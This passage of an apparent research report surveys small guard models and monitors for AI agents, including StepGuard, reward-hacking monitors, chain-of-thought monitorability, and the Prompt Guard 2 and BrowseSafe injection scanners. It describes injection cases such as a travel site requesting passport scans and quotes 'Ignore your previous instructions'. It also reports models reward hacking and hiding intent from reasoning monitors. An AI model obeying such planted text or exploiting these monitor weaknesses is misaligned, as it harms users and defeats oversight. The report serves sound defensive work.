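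The process produced 10,815 examples, from which the researchers drew 7,000 for training. In 62.9% of the full collection, the danger is indirect prompt injection, meaning instructions planted in content the agent reads. Another 29% involve other outside material, such as malicious tools, misleading tool descriptions and unreliable information. No category covers an agent that oversteps an ordinary request with no outside trigger, although in 8.2% of the examples the agent fails by exceeding the scope of its task. StepGuard's training therefore included far more examples of misled agents than of overeager ones.

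### Giving more weight to the more common mistake

The first training stage is distillation. GPT-5.4, a large OpenAI model, wrote answers for 3,000 examples, and the researchers discarded the answers that contradicted the labels. The small model learned to reproduce the rest. After this stage, it correctly flagged 91.1% of unsafe cases but passed only 69.3% of safe ones, so it would have blocked almost a third of harmless actions.

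The second stage uses 4,000 further examples and the same kind of reinforcement learning that Zhang and colleagues used for MobileGrail. An answer gets half a point for the right verdict and another half for also naming the right kind of risk.

StepGuard's training adds a rule that looks at how often the guard is currently right about safe cases and about unsafe ones. The class with the lower accuracy receives a weight of

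1 + λ × (the gap between the two accuracies),

while the other class keeps a weight of 1. The constant λ sets how strongly the rule reacts. With λ = 2, chosen here only for illustration, the gap of 21.8 percentage points after distillation would give safe cases a weight of about 1.44, so each would change the model 44% more than an unsafe case would. As the gap closes, the weight falls back towards 1. If the guard then starts to miss too many attacks, the extra weight moves to the unsafe cases.

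The full rule ignores small gaps, limits the effect of large ones and can target a nonzero gap. It also corrects for uneven numbers of safe and unsafe cases, so if only 25 of 100 cases are safe, each safe case counts double.

Zheng and colleagues compared several ways of training from the same starting point:

| Training | Safe cases passed | Unsafe cases caught |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 69.3% | 91.1% |
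| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 75.3% | 88.3% |
| Fixed extra weight on safe cases | 85.4% | 77.5% |
| Weight that follows the gap | 78.4% | 86.4% |

Fixed weights overcorrected, and the guard missed more than a fifth of the unsafe cases. The adjustable weight avoided this, but overall accuracy rose only from 81.5% with ordinary reinforcement learning to 82.2%. Adjusting the weight mainly changes which mistakes the guard makes rather than how many.

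That change still helped when the guard protected a running agent. In one test, the agent completed 90.7% of its tasks, compared with 85.3% when the guard was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. In another, it completed 66.7%, compared with 60.0%. The share of successful attacks rose by only 0.3 percentage points in each test.

### Comparing small guards on single actions

Zheng and colleagues tested single actions on a benchmark from *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026), which labels individual tool calls in recorded agent runs. One part contains 1,220 steps from tasks with planted instructions, 352 of them unsafe. Zheng and colleagues also used 416 steps from another part, in which the user's own request may be harmful. About half of these steps are unsafe, with borderline cases removed.

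StepGuard's average accuracy over the two parts was 84.8%, compared with 81.3% for GPT-5.4 and 79.3% for Qwen3-4B, the general model StepGuard is built on. The models also differed widely in the kinds of mistakes they made, which average accuracy doesn't show. The recall and false-positive rates below are approximate, calculated per step rather than per task from the published accuracy and F1 scores and the number of safe and unsafe steps.

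| Guard | Parameters | Average accuracy | Injection: recall | Injection: false positives | Harmful requests: recall | Harmful requests: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StepGuard | 4 billion | 84.8% | 99% | 6% | 79% | 31% |
| TS-Guard | 7 billion | 84.0% | 73% | 1% | 76% | 24% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, prompted | 397 billion | 82.9% | 98% | 7% | 98% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | not public | 81.3% | 98% | 8% | 100% | 63% |
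| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 4 billion | 79.3% | 62% | 3% | 53% | 9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 77.6% | 17% | 4% | 82% | 18% |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 75.6% | 0% | 0% | 67% | 7% |
| AgentDoG | 4 billion | 52.5% | 100% | 65% | 96% | 95% |

StepGuard is about as good as the two very large models on planted instructions. On harmful requests, its higher accuracy comes entirely from blocking fewer safe steps. GPT-5.4 let almost no unsafe steps through, while StepGuard let through about a fifth of them. Someone who cared mostly about catching unsafe steps, and could tolerate more safe steps being blocked, would prefer GPT-5.4 for harmful requests.

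Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard are twice StepGuard's size but were trained to moderate chat. Their average F1 scores were 54.2 and 38.6, compared with 84.1 for StepGuard. They do reasonably well when the user asks for something harmful, because the request contains the evidence, but an injected action often has nothing offensive in it. For example, sending money to account B looks like any other transfer unless the guard checks that the user asked for account A.

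In Mou and colleagues' own tests on steps with planted instructions, Qwen3Guard caught only 1.7% of the unsafe steps and Llama Guard 3 caught 21.9%.

Mou and colleagues' guard, TS-Guard, first decides whether the user's request is harmful and whether the proposed action is linked to an attack, then whether the action is safe. They compared it with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. On the steps with planted instructions, GPT-4o caught every unsafe one but, judging by its scores, also flagged about 62% of the safe ones. TS-Guard caught 89% and flagged about 7%. Zheng and colleagues found that TS-Guard caught only 73% of the unsafe steps in the same set, which suggests that the set-up affects results considerably and that differences of a few points between guards mean little.

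### Guarding a 35-billion-parameter agent

Zheng and colleagues then tested StepGuard as a monitor of a running agent, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on three benchmarks. AgentDojo and AgentDyn give an agent ordinary tasks and plant instructions in the material it reads. AgentHarm measures how far an agent goes in carrying out harmful requests and how many harmless ones it completes.

| Test and measure | No guard | Qwen3-4B, prompted | StepGuard |
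|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | 25.1% | 12.3% | 1.2% |
| AgentDojo: tasks completed | 89.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% |
| AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | 21.2% | 15.7% | 9.3% |
| AgentDyn: tasks completed | 73.3% | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| AgentHarm: score for harmful actions | 22.8 | 14.0 | 3.4 |
| AgentHarm: harmless tasks completed | 70.9% | 67.3% | 52.8% |

In the main result, which averages AgentDojo and AgentDyn, successful attacks fell by 77.3% and the share of tasks completed fell by 2.8 percentage points. On AgentDojo, almost all of the protection came without hindering the agent's work, but on AgentDyn, nearly half of the attacks that had succeeded without a guard still succeeded with one.

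The headline result leaves out AgentHarm, where the agent's useful work fell by 18 points. That loss fits the step-level results, where StepGuard wrongly blocked almost a third of the safe steps in tasks of this type. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that none of the guards they tried offered a good trade-off there.

The guard took about 0.6 seconds and generated about 195 tokens (words or parts of words) per check on the server. An AgentDojo task needed only about four checks, so the checks made up 7% of the total time. A phone agent would probably need more checks for the same job, since it may take several taps to do what one tool call does.

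The gap between guard and agent was also narrower than their sizes, 4 billion and 35 billion parameters, suggest. The "A3B" in the agent's name means it uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token. It is still the stronger model, because it can draw on knowledge and skills stored in the rest of its parameters. But monitoring it is a much weaker test of a 4-billion-parameter guard than monitoring the best commercial agents would be.

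Most of the danger in these tests also came from outside the agent, in instructions written by an attacker. A more capable agent doesn't make these attacks harder for the guard to recognise, but it may fall for fewer of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model withstood 99.79% of indirect injection attempts in the company's automated test, up from 96.23%. These figures aren't directly comparable with AgentDojo's because the tests use different attacks, but a guard that has mostly learned to catch injections will have less to do as agents get better at resisting them.

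### How much training can replace size

Three of the guards in the comparison are built on four-billion-parameter models from the same family. With only a prompt, Qwen3-4B missed 38% of the injected actions. AgentDoG, an earlier guard from the Shanghai laboratory behind *AgentDoG2*, caught them all but blocked 65% of the safe steps. StepGuard caught 99% of the injected actions and blocked 6% of the safe steps. Model size can't explain these differences. AgentDoG was trained to judge finished trajectories, and that skill didn't carry over well to judging single actions.

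StepGuard's training data contained few harmful requests, so in a further experiment Zheng and colleagues trained a separate version with 1,000 added examples of harmful intent. Its accuracy on the harmful-request steps rose by 8.3 percentage points, while its F1 on the injected steps fell by only 0.2. Adding these examples helped more than moving from a 4-billion-parameter model to a prompted 397-billion-parameter one.

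The training also carried over to some dangers that the guard had not been trained on. The researchers trained one version on only two of the eight sources of danger (harmful user instructions and indirect injection) and tested it on the other six. It was right 74.9% of the time, compared with 49.6% for the untrained model and 76.8% for a version trained on all eight.

These results are good evidence that a small model can learn to check whether an action fits a request. They are weaker evidence that it will handle the situations that arise on a real device, because language models generated the training data and the six "new" dangers belong to the same classification scheme as the two in training.

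To test StepGuard on data other than their own, the researchers took 100 agent runs from an NVIDIA dataset and checked the labels by hand. StepGuard flagged 88% of the unsafe runs and passed 76% of the safe ones. It was given each run in full, which makes the task easier in some ways than judging an action before it happens.

The very large models had none of this training and still caught 98% to 100% of the unsafe steps in both parts of the benchmark. Training seems able to make up for a model's small size on dangers included in the training data or closely resembling them. Developers need to anticipate fewer dangers with a larger model, though a prompt alone doesn't stop it from blocking too many safe steps.

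### Models that cheat on their tasks

Catching an agent that cheats is a harder test because the agent's work hides what went wrong. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored without doing the task as intended.

Researchers trained language models on two deliberately flawed versions of a mathematics task. In the first, the correct answer appeared at the front of the question, disguised as a problem number. In the second, the scoring software accepted any negative number as correct. The models learned to exploit both flaws. One model worked through an equation, arrived at 22 and then answered −22. To find out which answers depended on the disguised number, the researchers replaced it with a wrong one and checked whether the model failed.

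Qwen models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters then served as monitors. Each took the question and the cheating model's full written reasoning as input and classified the solution as genuine or not. They ran after the fact on research hardware, not on a device.

Larger monitors did better against all eight cheating models, but the 72-billion-parameter monitor was not much better than the 14-billion-parameter one. Stronger cheating models wrote more convincing reasoning, and the monitors' F1 scores were lower against them. Zhou and colleagues saw the same pattern with honest mistakes in mathematics, where a stronger solver's errors were harder to reject.

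These monitors were often much larger than the models they judged. In a coding version of the test, a 32-billion-parameter monitor checked a cheating model with 3 billion parameters, and its F1 stayed below 0.1 (1 is perfect). The monitor was capable enough, but the cheating model copied a solution from the prompt and then wrote an ordinary-looking explanation, so the text contained little to detect. If a monitor ten times the agent's size can fail this way, a local monitor far smaller than the agent is unlikely to do better.

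The monitors did much better when cheating took some work. In one variation, the researchers replaced the answer with a small calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12. With enough of these calculations, the cheating model had to write some of them out, and the 72-billion-parameter monitor could spot them. A monitor is therefore more likely to catch a complicated scheme than a simple shortcut.

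Wang, Joshi and colleagues propose a different method for the simple cases. They cut the model's reasoning off at various points and force it to answer. A model that already has the answer from a shortcut does well even when cut off early, while one that solves the task legitimately needs most of its reasoning to score well. The method detected far more of the cheating than the monitors did, without needing a larger model. The provider of a cloud agent could use it, but a monitor on the user's phone could not, because it requires control over how the agent generates its text.

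### What happens when a small monitor meets a new kind of misbehaviour

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a wider comparison. It tested 22 models as monitors, 12 commercial and 10 open, on 1,505 pairs of answers, each with one harmless answer and one containing misbehaviour. The misbehaviour falls into three groups: breaking safety or permission rules, giving in to a hint or a user's opinion against the evidence, and specification gaming, which includes reward hacking. The pairs cover questions, code and reasoning but not phone actions, and none of the monitors ran on a phone.

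Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Monitors that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates. The open models, the ones a person could run locally, mostly missed more than the commercial ones. Size alone didn't make a monitor usable, since Llama 3.1 flagged a large share of harmless answers at both 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

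Asking monitors to quote the evidence for each alarm made them miss fewer broken safety rules but raise many more false alarms. Perhaps the request biased them toward finding something suspicious. It helped little with answers in which the model gave in to a hint, since no single sentence in those answers shows the problem.

The most relevant experiment for small guards starts from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the same model that Zheng and colleagues used for StepGuard. Yang and colleagues built 153,581 training examples and tried several selections from them:

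- Training on safety violations in code cut the miss rate for that kind of violation from 59% to 0%, with only 3% false alarms. But the same monitor then missed 86% of specification gaming in code.
- Training on answers that gave in to a hint produced low miss rates almost everywhere, but only because the monitor now flagged between 64% and 93% of the harmless answers.
- Training on everything lowered false alarms, but the monitor missed 70% of the specification gaming, which differed from anything in its training. Before training, it had missed 49%.

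In the last case, training made the monitor worse at recognising unfamiliar misbehaviour. A developer might not notice, because every test on familiar misbehaviour would show an improvement. An eight-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

StepGuard's success on unseen sources of danger does not necessarily contradict this, because the two tests require different kinds of generalisation. The guard can check for planted instructions in an email or a tool's description the same way, by comparing the agent's action with what the user asked for. Specification gaming often passes that check. For example, an agent that opens two flights and claims to have compared ten has done nothing the user forbade, so the monitor has to notice that it never opened the other eight.

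The training methods also differed. StepGuard learned from versions of a task that begin the same way, while Yang and colleagues didn't require matched pairs in training and note that they didn't test methods that do. Matched examples might reduce the problem, but until someone tests this on specification gaming, it is safer to assume that a small guard can reliably detect only the dangers on its list.

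### Reading the agent's reasoning or only its actions

All of the cheating tests above let the monitor read the reasoning the model wrote before its answer. Many recent models write out such reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and it can contain a plan that no single action shows. A local monitor usually doesn't have access to this text, so results for monitors that read it probably overstate what a local monitor could do.

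In some of the early work on monitoring this text, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4o in March 2025 to look for cheating in the reasoning of other models. According to a summary by Wang, Joshi and colleagues, a monitor that read the reasoning did better than one that saw only the outcome. But when the researchers put strong pressure on the model during training, it learned to cheat without revealing its intention in the text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper from July 2025, called the method "a new and fragile opportunity" and raised the question of whether models would write differently once they detected that their reasoning was being read.

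OpenAI's later work, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), measures how useful an agent's reasoning is to a monitor. It defines monitorability as whether a monitor can predict a given property of the agent's behaviour from what it can see of the agent's thinking. This can fail because the relevant information is missing from the text or is in a form the monitor can't understand.

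They give the example of a model that skips the step 2 × 2 = 4 in a long multiplication. A monitor that can also compute 2 × 2 can still follow the written reasoning. But small monitors are at a disadvantage, because the weaker a monitor is relative to the agent, the more steps the agent can skip that the monitor can't fill in. A two-billion-parameter guard on a phone might not be able to follow the agent's reasoning even if the provider shared all of it.

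The reasoning of the newest models has also become less informative. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that 13 models rarely managed to follow instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. The best succeeded 15.4% of the time. OpenAI took this as a sign that models would also struggle to hide things from a monitor. Six months later, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra controls its reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to mention incriminating information in it.

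This trend may not be permanent. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) finds that further training can restore much of the lost information in models whose reasoning has become hard to monitor, and can make the reasoning of other models more informative too. But only the provider can do this training, and its own monitors would benefit first. OpenAI monitors all outside use of Astra in which the model calls tools, which it says takes significant computing power. That monitor runs on the provider's side and can use far more computing power than a phone could supply.

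A monitor that sees only actions can miss most misbehaviour. *Can Reasoning Models Obfuscate Reasoning?* (2025) found that when the monitored model made no attempt at concealment, a small monitor reading its reasoning caught about 96% of the misbehaviour, while even the strongest monitors limited to actions caught no more than 20%.

How much is lost depends on the task. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested small models that run text through the same layers several times. When the monitor saw only actions, one model with 2.6 billion parameters scored 95.6% for monitorability on legal judgment questions but only about 4% on health and safety questions. Averages over many tasks can therefore hide cases where a monitor that sees only actions barely works.

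Monitors that don't need the agent's reasoning are still worth building. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) restricts its main monitors to actions because the reasoning may be unavailable or may misrepresent what the agent is doing. In a side experiment, though, access to the reasoning helped when the agent wrote openly about a hidden task that its tool calls didn't reveal. Anthropic withholds the agent's prose from its classifier for coding actions.

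The reasoning adds little for many of the dangers on a phone, such as the payment to the wrong Daniel. Losing it matters most when the agent has a goal of its own.

Ordinary software can make up for part of what a small monitor lacks. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, gave hints to six relatively weak monitors that watched a stronger coding agent, Claude Opus 4.6, without seeing its reasoning. The hints come from three tools:

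- One tool records which files and programs each command touches and links related steps. If the agent writes a file early on and runs it much later, the monitor sees the connection.
- Standard security scanners mark passwords, keys and known risky patterns.
- A separate model reads only the user's request and lists the operations it permits. Fixed rules then compare each command's effects with that list.

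The first monitor pass picks out suspicious steps, and a second pass judges only those steps together with their hints, so a weak model doesn't have to both find one bad command in a long text and assess it there. Like MobileGrail's authorization record, this means the monitor no longer has to keep track of everything itself, but here software does much of the tracking.

At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless trajectories, five of the six monitors had their highest recall with the hints. The hints also helped all six rank dangerous trajectories above harmless ones. A computer could run most of these tools locally, although the researchers used a cloud model, GPT-4.1 mini, to list the permitted operations. A phone would need equivalent tools for taps, whose effects are harder to determine than those of a written command.

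Monitors do much worse on test sets designed to be hard for them than on earlier ones. The hints closed only part of that gap, correcting 21% to 32% of the cases the monitors had missed without them, depending on the type of failure.

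## Prompt Guard 2 and BrowseSafe: scanning web pages for planted instructions

A page scanner checks what an agent is about to read for prompt injections, whereas the guards described so far judge what the agent does. The scanner doesn't have to follow the task or identify what a button does, so it can be much smaller than MobileGrail, which has two billion parameters. The smallest scanner discussed here has 22 million. Google's Chrome and Anthropic's Claude Code also scan what their agents read, but Meta and Perplexity, which makes the AI browser Comet, have released scanners that anyone can download and test.

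### Turning a passage into a score

Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is a text classifier, so unlike a chatbot it writes nothing. It breaks a passage into tokens, processes them all together and produces two numbers, *b* for "benign" and *m* for "malicious". A standard formula turns these into a score between 0 and 1:

score = e^*m* / (e^*m* + e^*b*)

If *m* is 3 higher than *b*, the score is about 0.95. In Meta's developer guide *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, "Hello, world!" scores 0.001 and a passage that begins "Ignore your previous instructions" scores 1.000. The developer sets a threshold, and the software drops any passage that scores above it.

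Prompt Guard 2 comes in two sizes, 86M and 22M. According to Meta's model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the 86M version takes 92.4 milliseconds to check 512 tokens on an A100, a data-centre processor, and the 22M version takes 19.3. Meta recommends the 22M version for English text on limited hardware. The number in each name covers only some of the model's parameters. The 86M version has about 300 million in total because it also needs a large table for the vocabulary of many languages.

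Meta's tests of the first two versions of Prompt Guard show that a classifier can have a high overall score and still miss most attacks at the low false-positive rate a scanner needs. AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks attacks above harmless text across all thresholds, rose only from 0.987 to 0.998 between versions. But at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless texts, recall, the share of attacks caught, rose from 21.2% to 97.5%. Meta attributes the gain to a change in training that penalizes overconfident scores on harmless text. The test used jailbreaks, which are messages written to make a model drop its safety rules, rather than web pages.

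Prompt Guard 2 flags only text that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. The first version also had a label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions by accident, but Meta dropped it after finding the category too broad to be useful.

Meta therefore doesn't intend the classifier to work alone. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025) presents it as one of three parts of a security system that Meta uses in production. The others are CodeShield, which scans code that an agent writes for security flaws, and AlignmentCheck, which examines the agent's reasoning for signs that it has strayed from the user's task. Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* gives the example of a travel site that tells the agent to send the customer's passport scans to an outside address "to better complete" the planning. The site's text doesn't tell the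 agent to ignore its instructions, so Meta assigns this attack to AlignmentCheck alone.

In Meta's test on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Zheng and colleagues also used for StepGuard, the larger Prompt Guard 2 classifier prevented 81.2% of attacks at a setting that reduced the agent's useful work by 3%. The 22M version prevented 78.4%, and the best of three competing detectors prevented 22.2%. *Cybersecurity for Agents* reports that attack success fell from 17.6% to 1.7% with LlamaFirewall. A local monitor could run Prompt Guard 2 but usually not AlignmentCheck, which needs the agent's reasoning.

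### Realistic pages with harmless distractors

Most earlier tests of injection detectors used short, obvious attacks. In *BrowseSafe*, Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025) built a harder test from material collected by a browser agent with millions of users. They took text from real websites, removed personal details and put it into HTML pages with eight styles of layout. They planted an attack in about half of the 14,719 pages. They trained a model on 11,039 of these pages and used the other 3,680 as the test.

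Some attacks are in parts of the code that visitors never see, such as comments or hidden form fields. Others are in visible paragraphs that a language model rewrote so that the attack matched the rest of the page. One example looks like a routine customer-service notice but directs records to an address at a lookalike domain.

The researchers also added distractors, harmless elements that resemble attacks. Real pages contain plenty of them, such as descriptions for screen readers and hidden security codes in forms. In early experiments without distractors, the detectors memorized words that are common in attacks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless pages passed. Across more than 20 models, it was about 90% on pages with no distractors and 81% on pages with three. More distractors made little further difference. The 90% figure is rough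 because only 44 test pages had no distractors.

Visible attacks were much harder to detect than hidden ones. Balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%, averaged about 91% for attacks in HTML comments and about 75% for attacks in rewritten paragraphs.

### From page to verdict

BrowseSafe is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba. It has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, as did the agent that StepGuard guarded. This mixture-of-experts design, which divides the parameters among many small networks, makes it much faster than an ordinary model of its size.

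BrowseSafe starts a scan whenever the agent uses a tool that can return outside content, such as a web page, an email or a calendar entry. It checks the raw content rather than another model's summary, which an attack could have influenced. The scan runs while the agent plans its next step, which hides most of the delay.

Perplexity's *BrowseSafe* model card gives a limit of 16,384 tokens per input, so the software splits longer pages into chunks that don't overlap and scans them in parallel. If the model flags any chunk as an attack, the software blocks the whole page. This way it can catch an attack at the end of a long page, but a harmless page also has more chances to trigger a false alarm.

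The effect is larger for Prompt Guard 2, which takes only 512 tokens at a time. The longest pages in the BrowseSafe test have about 80,000 tokens, or 157 segments. If a scanner wrongly flagged 0.1% of segments, and the errors were independent, it would block about 15% of harmless pages of that length. Splitting can also hide an attack whose parts fall in different segments, such as a footer line that only matters in combination with code at the top of the page.

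When BrowseSafe flags a page, the agent receives a notice that the content was unsafe but no details of the attack, because those could still mislead the agent, or help the attacker if the agent repeated them. For scores near the threshold, Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues propose sending the page to a slower reasoning model. If the classifier runs on a laptop, that model would usually have to run in the cloud. The researchers also suggest stricter checks on the agent's later actions if the system lets a borderline page through, but they haven't measured whether this helps.

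### What the benchmark scores mean

The table compares several models on the 3,680 test pages. The false-positive rates are per page and follow from the published scores.

| Model | F1 | Attacks caught | Harmless pages flagged | Typical time per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe | 0.904 | 84.1% | about 2% | under 1 second |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 0.863 | 80.1% | about 6% | 23 to 36 seconds |
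| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 0.855 | 79.2% | about 6% | about 2 seconds |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.810 | 86.6% | about 27% | not stated |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.796 | 66.4% | under 1% | not stated |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 0.360 | 22.1% | under 1% | 0.19 seconds |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 0.350 | 21.3% | under 1% | 0.19 seconds |

The large general models date from 2025 and worked from a prompt alone. Sonnet 4.5 also refused to classify several hundred of the pages.

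BrowseSafe has an F1 of about 90%, but its detection rate is 84.1%, so it missed about one attack in six. Haiku 4.5 caught slightly more attacks but flagged more than a quarter of the harmless pages. On attacks in other languages, BrowseSafe's balanced accuracy was 82%, which works out to catching about two thirds of them. The Decoder, a news site, reported that these attacks reduce the detection rate to 76%, but that figure is the balanced accuracy averaged over all the models in the study. Security researchers outside Perplexity have also got attacks past BrowseSafe with standard techniques, according to eSecurity Planet's *Red-Teaming BrowseSafe Exposes AI Browser Guardrail Gaps*.

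Prompt Guard 2 did badly mainly because the test contains many attacks that it isn't meant to flag, such as notices that give a lookalike address but don't ask anyone to ignore their instructions. Judging by its scores for each placement, the larger version caught about half of the attacks in HTML comments and almost none in rewritten visible text. Its low false-positive rate could still make it useful as a lightweight first filter for crude attacks.

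Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues measured a time of 0.19 seconds for Prompt Guard 2 on an ordinary processor, which is encouraging for local use. But the 86M version takes almost half that long to process a single 512-token segment on an A100 GPU, so the 0.19 seconds probably doesn't cover every segment of a long page.

Half of the test pages contain an attack. If only one page in 1,000 did, the rate used earlier, less than 5% of BrowseSafe's alarms would be correct. Data from Perplexity's follow-up study, *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), suggest that false alarms are a real problem. The study started with about 603,000 pages that the classifier in a working browser agent had flagged, plus others that matched suspicious phrases. Three large models then voted on whether each page contained an attack. Only 58,036 pages remained after the vote and the removal of duplicates,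 so at most about one in ten of the classifier's alarms were confirmed. The classifier may have been deliberately set to flag too much, and the models may have missed some attacks.

### An advantage from the training data

BrowseSafe was trained on pages that came from the same process as the test pages, while the other models hadn't seen any of them. Part of its lead probably comes from having learned what these particular attacks look like and where they tend to appear. Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues say that most of the other models would match or beat BrowseSafe if fine-tuned on the same data.

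To see how much the model depends on familiar examples, they trained new versions with some of the variety left out:

| What the model had not seen in training | F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (ordinary split) | 0.905 |
| The websites in the test | 0.935 |
| The types of attack in the test | 0.863 |
| The places where the attacks sit | 0.788 |

The specialized classifier had no trouble with new websites. But when attacks appeared in unfamiliar parts of a page, which an attacker is free to choose, it did worse than GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 had done on the ordinary test without task-specific training.

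*BrowseSafe++* partly fixes the test. It has 38,675 pairs of pages, and the injections in 32,187 of them come from real websites. Each pair contains a page with an injection and the same page without it, so a detector can't succeed by learning that attacks appear on certain kinds of sites.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues used the pairs to train two detectors with 0.8 billion parameters each, one for text and one for screenshots. As well as learning to classify each page, the detector incurs a penalty if the attacked page doesn't score clearly higher than its twin. If *a* is the attacked page's raw score and *c* is the clean one's, the penalty for the text detector is

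ln(1 + e^(0.5 − (*a* − *c*))).

The penalty is about 0.97 when both pages score the same and about 0.01 when the attacked page scores 5 points higher. The pages differ only in the injection, so the detector can reduce the penalty only by responding to that injection.

The researchers tested each model on the HTML, a simplified text and the accessibility text of every page. The ranges below cover all three versions.

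| Detector | F1 | Harmless pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard, 0.8 billion parameters | 93.0–98.3 | 1.4–7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, prompted | 91.3–91.6 | 13.8–15.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, prompted | 84.4–86.5 | 3.8–4.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, prompted | 61.6–69.0 | 41.6–56.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 19.8–26.2 | 1.4–6.5% |

A detector with less than a billion parameters beat some of the strongest models available, while the untuned Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the same family as BrowseSafe's base model, did poorly. Training data matters more than size for this task, as it did for StepGuard on injected actions.

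Like BrowseSafe, however, the small detector had an advantage on this test because it trained on 29,500 pairs from the same collection. The collection also favours attacks that existing tools can detect, since it included a real page only if Perplexity's classifier or list of suspicious phrases flagged it and large models then agreed. The test therefore omits attacks that got past all of these checks, which are the ones a user would most want a scanner to catch.

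### Which scanners fit on a laptop or phone

The news site TechDefused reported Perplexity's claim that BrowseSafe has open weights, runs locally and can scan every page without slowing users down. Open weights let anyone download the model, but running it locally requires hardware that can handle it.

At 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter, 30 billion parameters take up about 15 GB. The published file uses 16 bits per parameter, so it takes up about four times as much space. Using only 3 billion parameters at a time saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need any of the others.

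| Scanner | Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 0.3 billion | 0.6 GB | 0.15 GB |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 0.8 billion | 1.6 GB | 0.4 GB |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 20 billion | 40 GB | 10 GB |
| BrowseSafe | 31 billion | 62 GB | 15.5 GB |

These estimates leave out the memory needed to process the page itself. A laptop with 16 GB couldn't hold BrowseSafe at 4 bits alongside an operating system and a browser. One with 32 GB probably could, but with little memory to spare. An ordinary phone couldn't hold it. Even MobileGrail, at about a fifteenth of the size, takes up a lot of a phone's memory.

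Comet doesn't seem to depend on a local copy of BrowseSafe. According to Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026), Comet stores browsing data on the user's machine but runs chat and agent sessions on Perplexity's servers. BrowseSafe checks content before it reaches the agent, so it most likely runs on the servers too, after the page has left the device.

BrowseSafe-Guard is the most promising candidate for a phone or an ordinary laptop. It outputs a single score, whereas MobileGrail takes time to write out its reasoning. On a data-centre processor, BrowseSafe-Guard took 81 to 213 milliseconds per page, depending on the format. A phone would take longer, possibly much longer for a page with tens of thousands of tokens, but nobody has published a measurement.

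### What a page scanner misses

Detecting an injection and resisting it are separate skills. Chen, Zhang and colleagues gave 15 models the same pages twice, once to classify and once while working on a task as agents. In 74% of the cases where a model followed a planted instruction, the same model had recognized the attack when asked to look for one. A separate scanner can therefore help even if it is no more capable than the agent, because it only has to look for attacks.

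Many planted instructions fail even without a scanner. In a test with 1,024 tasks, attacks copied unchanged from the benchmark succeeded against Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite only 4.0% of the time. BrowseSafe-Guard cut that to 1.4%, but it also blocked 6.9% of the clean versions of the pages, which lowered the share of tasks completed on them from 97.9% to 91.2%. Most pages a person visits are clean, so at this setting the scanner would probably do more harm than good for an agent that faces only copied attacks like these. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms to about 1% but misses more attacks. The scanner was less effective against attackers who could revise their text after each failure.

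A scanner also lacks the context to judge instructions such as the false "new number" for Daniel. In the *BrowseSafe++* tests, the detectors received the page but not the user's request.

Some dangers involve no hostile text. Meta's documentation describes a coding agent that looks for an example of a database query and finds a popular post with an unintended security flaw. The post contains no planted instructions, so Prompt Guard isn't triggered and the agent copies the flaw. LlamaFirewall catches it only when CodeShield checks the code the agent has written. Similarly, an agent can read a clean contact list and still pay the wrong Daniel. A page scanner has nothing to flag, so only a check on the payment itself could stop the mistake.

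## Chrome: checking the agent's actions, pages and sites

Google's Chrome browser combines a page scanner with a check on each action and limits on which sites the agent can use. Its agent, auto browse, became available in January 2026 to paying subscribers in the United States. According to 9to5Google's *Chrome rolling out Gemini 3-powered ‘auto browse’ with Google AI Pro* (2026), the agent acts on the user's device but relies on a cloud model. Its clicks therefore go through the local browser, where a monitor could block them. Google often doesn't say whether Chrome's own checks run on the device.

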